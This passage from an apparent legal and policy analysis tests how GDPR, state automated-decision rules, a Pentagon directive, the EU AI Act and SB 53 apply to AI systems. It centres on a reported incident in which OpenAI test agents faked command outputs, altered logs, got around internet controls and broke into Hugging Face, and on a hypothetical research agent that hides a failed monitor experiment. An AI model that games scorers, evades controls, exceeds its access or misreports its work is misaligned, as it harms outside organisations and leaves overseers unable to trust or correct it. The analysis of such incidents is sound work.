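The agents then tried to make the cheating look legitimate, because they had wrongly inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated. Some agents ended their own runs to trigger traps that would send back information about the scorer. Agents faked the output of a command in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those the investigators had, although all the fakes the investigators saw were trials that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some activity logs, but not the ones OpenAI used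 to produce the transcripts.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Agents inferred that the site might hold material about their tasks. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and one agent worked out how to make the company's servers release unrelated files. Hundreds of agents were using this method within hours. Between 11 and 13 July, agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

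About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The copies in the test ran with fewer safeguards than the commercial version.

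*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* examines the agents' written reasoning to identify their motives. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some wanted solutions to specific tasks, or credentials that others could use. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but in one of the worst examples, an agent submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part.

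Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI received an alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking its own infrastructure. It connected the two incidents on 20 July after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and announced its role the next day. By 25 July it had stopped training and running the internal model.

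The evidence about what the agents did that week is good. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and worked at OpenAI for six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI did not pay them. But their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, and they did not check OpenAI's own report, so the account of the warnings OpenAI missed comes mainly from OpenAI itself. The agents' written reasoning is also only partial evidence of why they acted.

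### Applying the definitions to the break-in

These agents showed goal-directedness and oversight evasion about as clearly as any real case has. They tried one method after another to complete their tasks, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, and tampered with logs. The evidence of deception is less clear because most of their tricks targeted a scoring program, which has no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

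Article 22 and the state rules on automated decisions don't apply, because the agents made no decision about a loan, a job or anything similar. The agents did use personal data, since the credentials belonged to individual users.

The Pentagon's directive does not cover the agents, because OpenAI is not part of the military and the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities. Its phrase "select and engage targets" still describes their behaviour well, since they chose Hugging Face themselves and attacked it without further instructions.

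The agents meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, but the Act excludes testing before release, and a hacking test isn't one of its high-risk uses. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models concern models on the market, so they are easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol than to the internal model that did most of the damage.

SB 53 comes closest. If the internal model used more than 10²⁶ operations, which is likely because OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had to assess the catastrophic risks of using it internally. Whether it also had to report the break-in is harder to answer. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage seems to have been far below a billion dollars, so only the deception clause could apply. It raises three difficulties:

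- The agents' tricks have to count as deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer". Faked command outputs that fool an automatic scorer are a borderline case. Agents also forged credentials that OpenAI's own server accepted, which looks more like deceiving the developer's controls.
- The clause's exclusion for tests must not apply. It probably doesn't, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception.
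- The event has to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperated to take over parts of another company's systems, and OpenAI took a week to notice. This seems enough, although OpenAI could reply that the agents were after test answers and that the consequences were limited.

On balance there is a good case that the break-in was reportable, but a company's lawyers could reasonably disagree.

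A report on the break-in would have added little, since OpenAI announced it within a day of making the connection. An earlier report, on the administrator-level compromise that OpenAI discovered on 5 July, might have helped more. If that compromise was already a critical safety incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's 72-hour deadline, had its act been in force, would have fallen on 8 July, as the agents were getting back onto the internet.

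### A research agent that hides a failed experiment

An agent at an AI company is testing a new monitor, software meant to catch other agents misbehaving. The agent runs eight experiments overnight. The monitor catches nearly all the attacks that researchers planted in seven of them, but misses 30 out of 100 in the eighth. The agent has learned in training that reports without failures get better ratings, so it moves the eighth result to a folder that nobody opens and reports seven successful experiments.

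Article 22 and the state rules on automated decisions do not apply because the agent has made no decision about a person, and the Pentagon's directive does not apply because the agent isn't a weapon. The agent is an AI system under the EU AI Act, but the exclusion for research probably covers it. Even if it doesn't, helping with experiments isn't a high-risk use.

SB 53's deception clause fits this agent better than it fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This agent hid a result from its supervisors, who work for the developer, and nobody had designed a test to make it do so. The developer could still argue that a research report isn't part of the company's "controls or monitoring". That argument is weak if the supervisors rely on these reports to keep track of the agent's work.

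The condition about catastrophic risk causes more trouble because it makes reporting depend on what the agent hid. A company that relies on a monitor that can miss 30% of attacks is plausibly in greater danger, so the developer may have to report the incident. If the eighth experiment had been about a slightly faster training method, the agent could have hidden it in the same way and for the same reason, but the developer would have had nothing to report. An alignment researcher would worry about both cases, because an agent that hides a harmless failure may also hide a dangerous one.

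California anticipated incidents of this kind. Its reporting form must include a question about whether an incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. But somebody has to discover the hidden folder before anyone can report it. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in partly because a victim had noticed the attack and published an account of it. The research agent's conduct has no victim outside the company who could do the same.

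### The results

The table gives the result for each system and the words or conditions that decide it.

| System | GDPR, Article 22 | State rules on ADMT | Pentagon directive | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring formula | Covered: "solely" | Colorado: covered, "materially influence". California: partly, "substantially replace", with exemptions for federally regulated data | Not covered: not a weapon | Partly: only if the formula results from inference | Not covered: too little computation |
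| Hiring model with a recruiter | Partly: "solely" depends on her review | Colorado: covered, "materially influence". California: partly, "substantially replace" depends on her review | Not covered: not a weapon | Covered: recruitment is a listed use | Not covered: no "catastrophic risk" |
| Drone targeting software | Not covered: national security | Not covered: no listed decision (Colorado); no business (California) | Partly: "select and engage", unless an officer selects each target | Not covered: exclusively military | Not covered: lawful federal activity |
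| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | Not covered: no "decision" about a person | Not covered: no decision about a person | Not covered: not military; "cyberspace capabilities" excluded | Not covered: testing before release, no listed use | Partly: internal risk assessment; perhaps "deceptive techniques" |
| Agent that hides an experiment | Not covered: no "decision" about a person | Not covered: no decision about a person | Not covered: not a weapon | Not covered: research, no listed use | Partly: "deceptive techniques", if catastrophic risk increased |

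The formula cannot plan, deceive anyone or resist correction, but more of these rules apply to it than to the agents that broke into another company. This is because most of the definitions depend on what happens to an individual or on what someone intends to use a system for, and both agents caused trouble during nominally harmless work. Five hand-picked cases can't prove that the law generally covers the least worrying systems best.

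Human involvement affects which rules apply only for the hiring model and the targeting software. In both cases, some of the rules no longer apply if a person conscientiously approves the system's list, even if the list is misleading. Nobody approved the attack on Hugging Face, but the lack of human approval didn't make any law apply, because the laws that treat the absence of a human as a danger cover only weapons or decisions about people.

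### Which exclusions matter most

One way to compare the exclusions is to remove each in turn and see whether any result changes.

Removing the personal data requirement from the state rules would not change any result in the table. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already handled personal data, and the research agent still would not have made a decision about anyone. The requirement of a decision about an individual is a much bigger reason that privacy law doesn't cover alignment failures. Removing it would achieve little, though, because notice to the affected person and a right to human review would be useless against an agent that breaks into a server.

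The Pentagon directive's exclusion of cyber activity doesn't change any result either, because OpenAI is a private company, but it would be decisive if the military used similar agents. Military agents that independently choose which foreign computers to attack could spread well beyond their intended targets, and after July 2026 it is hard to argue that such behaviour is only theoretical. This exclusion needs review more than any other in the directive.

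Internal use can affect whether the EU's AI Act applies, because the Act has exclusions for research and testing. But neither agent has a use on the Act's high-risk list, so making them high-risk would require changing both the exclusions and the list. A law can cover internal use without regulating every university laboratory. SB 53 does this by applying only to developers of very large models.

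The harm threshold is the only one of these exclusions whose removal alone would settle a case in the table. If SB 53 required developers to report any loss of control that led to unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, the attack on Hugging Face would clearly count, whether or not an automatic scorer can be deceived. The research agent's case would still depend on the deception clause, but if that clause did not mention catastrophic risk, the agent's developer would have no room to argue about the size of the risk.

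Lower thresholds would cover more than one company. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit by four advocacy groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, lists other incidents that became public after July. AI agents reportedly got into an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library, bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia and sent the Philadelphia police a false report. None of these seems to have come close to causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

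### False alarms

A privacy law should cover the credit formula. Its coverage by Article 22 is a false positive only if we expect the article to control dangerous AI, and the same is true of every other scorecard in Europe.

Such false alarms are usually a small burden, because a lender only has to send a letter or have an employee look at a file again. But an unnecessary senior review of a weapon takes up the time of some of the Pentagon's top officials, and if a ban on capable planners, which some researchers propose, applied to the wrong system, a company would lose the whole product.

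A single incident report takes little work, but large numbers of them take a lot. If California required one for every transcript in which an agent faked a command's output, a single week at OpenAI would have produced more than 96, and the transcripts the investigators saw were all obvious trials. A rule against unauthorised communication between agents would have had a similar effect in May, when an agent asked on a message board whether anyone had a missing file. OpenAI argues in its report that communication between agents is not inherently a problem, and at that point it hadn't obviously done any harm. Agents later used the same board to share stolen credentials, which a regulator reading the May notes could hardly have predicted.

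The alert of 27 June shows another drawback. A hacking test naturally sets off hacking alarms, which may be why the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. People who deal with many harmless alerts can easily dismiss a serious one, in a state office as well as in a company. Logging minor incidents without reporting each one could reduce this problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a similar proposal, in which companies record incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A law could require the log and let the regulator ask for details.

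### How far other law fills the gaps

The attack on Hugging Face may still have been illegal under other laws. Critics of AI-specific rules argue that older laws on computer crime, negligence, defective products and unfair business practices already deal with harmful conduct, whatever the technology. California's suit against OpenAI is an important test of this argument.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page. It does not list SB 53 there, but a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the unfair competition law. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses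 and without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. Boone reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company takes misalignment seriously and has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) gives some support to his point about other labs. It notes that Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across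 the industry. But other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI took enough care.

OpenAI's own report would help anyone who sued it for negligence. Its staff saw agents get onto the internet in May and found a compromised server on 5 July, and the company resumed testing two days later. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It can answer that the agents used previously unknown flaws in another company's software, and that it had closed the ones it knew about. A negligence claim also requires harm, and courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses such as the cost of an investigation.

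Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, connects the case with California's AB 316. Under that law, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not define autonomy in any detail, and the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

Computer crime law is hard to apply to the agents' actions. Alston & Bird (2026) explain that the same actions by a human would have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. But the act requires intent, and Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* also says it is uncertain how such laws apply when no individual directed the attack.

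Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon's website for its users. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recently held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user accesses Amazon's computers through the agent, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI rather than an outside user gave the agents their tasks, so a court might treat OpenAI as the one that accessed the servers. OpenAI would answer that it had asked the agents to solve a test inside a sandbox, whereas Perplexity's users wanted something from Amazon. Even if OpenAI lost that point, a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

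Product liability law fits systems that customers use. Florida's suit against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users included two product liability claims and two negligence claims, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. The product liability claims depend heavily on whether the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, as The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* explains. Hugging Face would have a harder time making such a claim, because OpenAI had not sold or released the model that did most of the damage.

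General law therefore covers much of what the definitions leave out when an agent hurts someone outside the company. It also helps with the formula and the hiring model, since a rejected applicant can sue for discrimination even if no definition of automated decision-making applies. It offers much less protection from the targeting software, because US courts rarely let victims of military operations sue.

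Laws on computer intrusion, negligence and product liability hardly help with the research agent. The agent had permission to use the company's computers, so it did not break into them. It hurt nobody, so there is no negligence claim, and it isn't a product, so product liability doesn't apply. If the company later releases a dangerous model because it trusted the faulty monitor, the victims may be able to sue, but they would have to trace their injury to one missing experiment.

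Even a strong general law depends on someone finding out what happened. In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If the accusation is true, a state with broad legal powers struggled to get the details of even a well-publicised attack. A specific duty to keep records and report incidents would give courts evidence they could use to apply the older laws.
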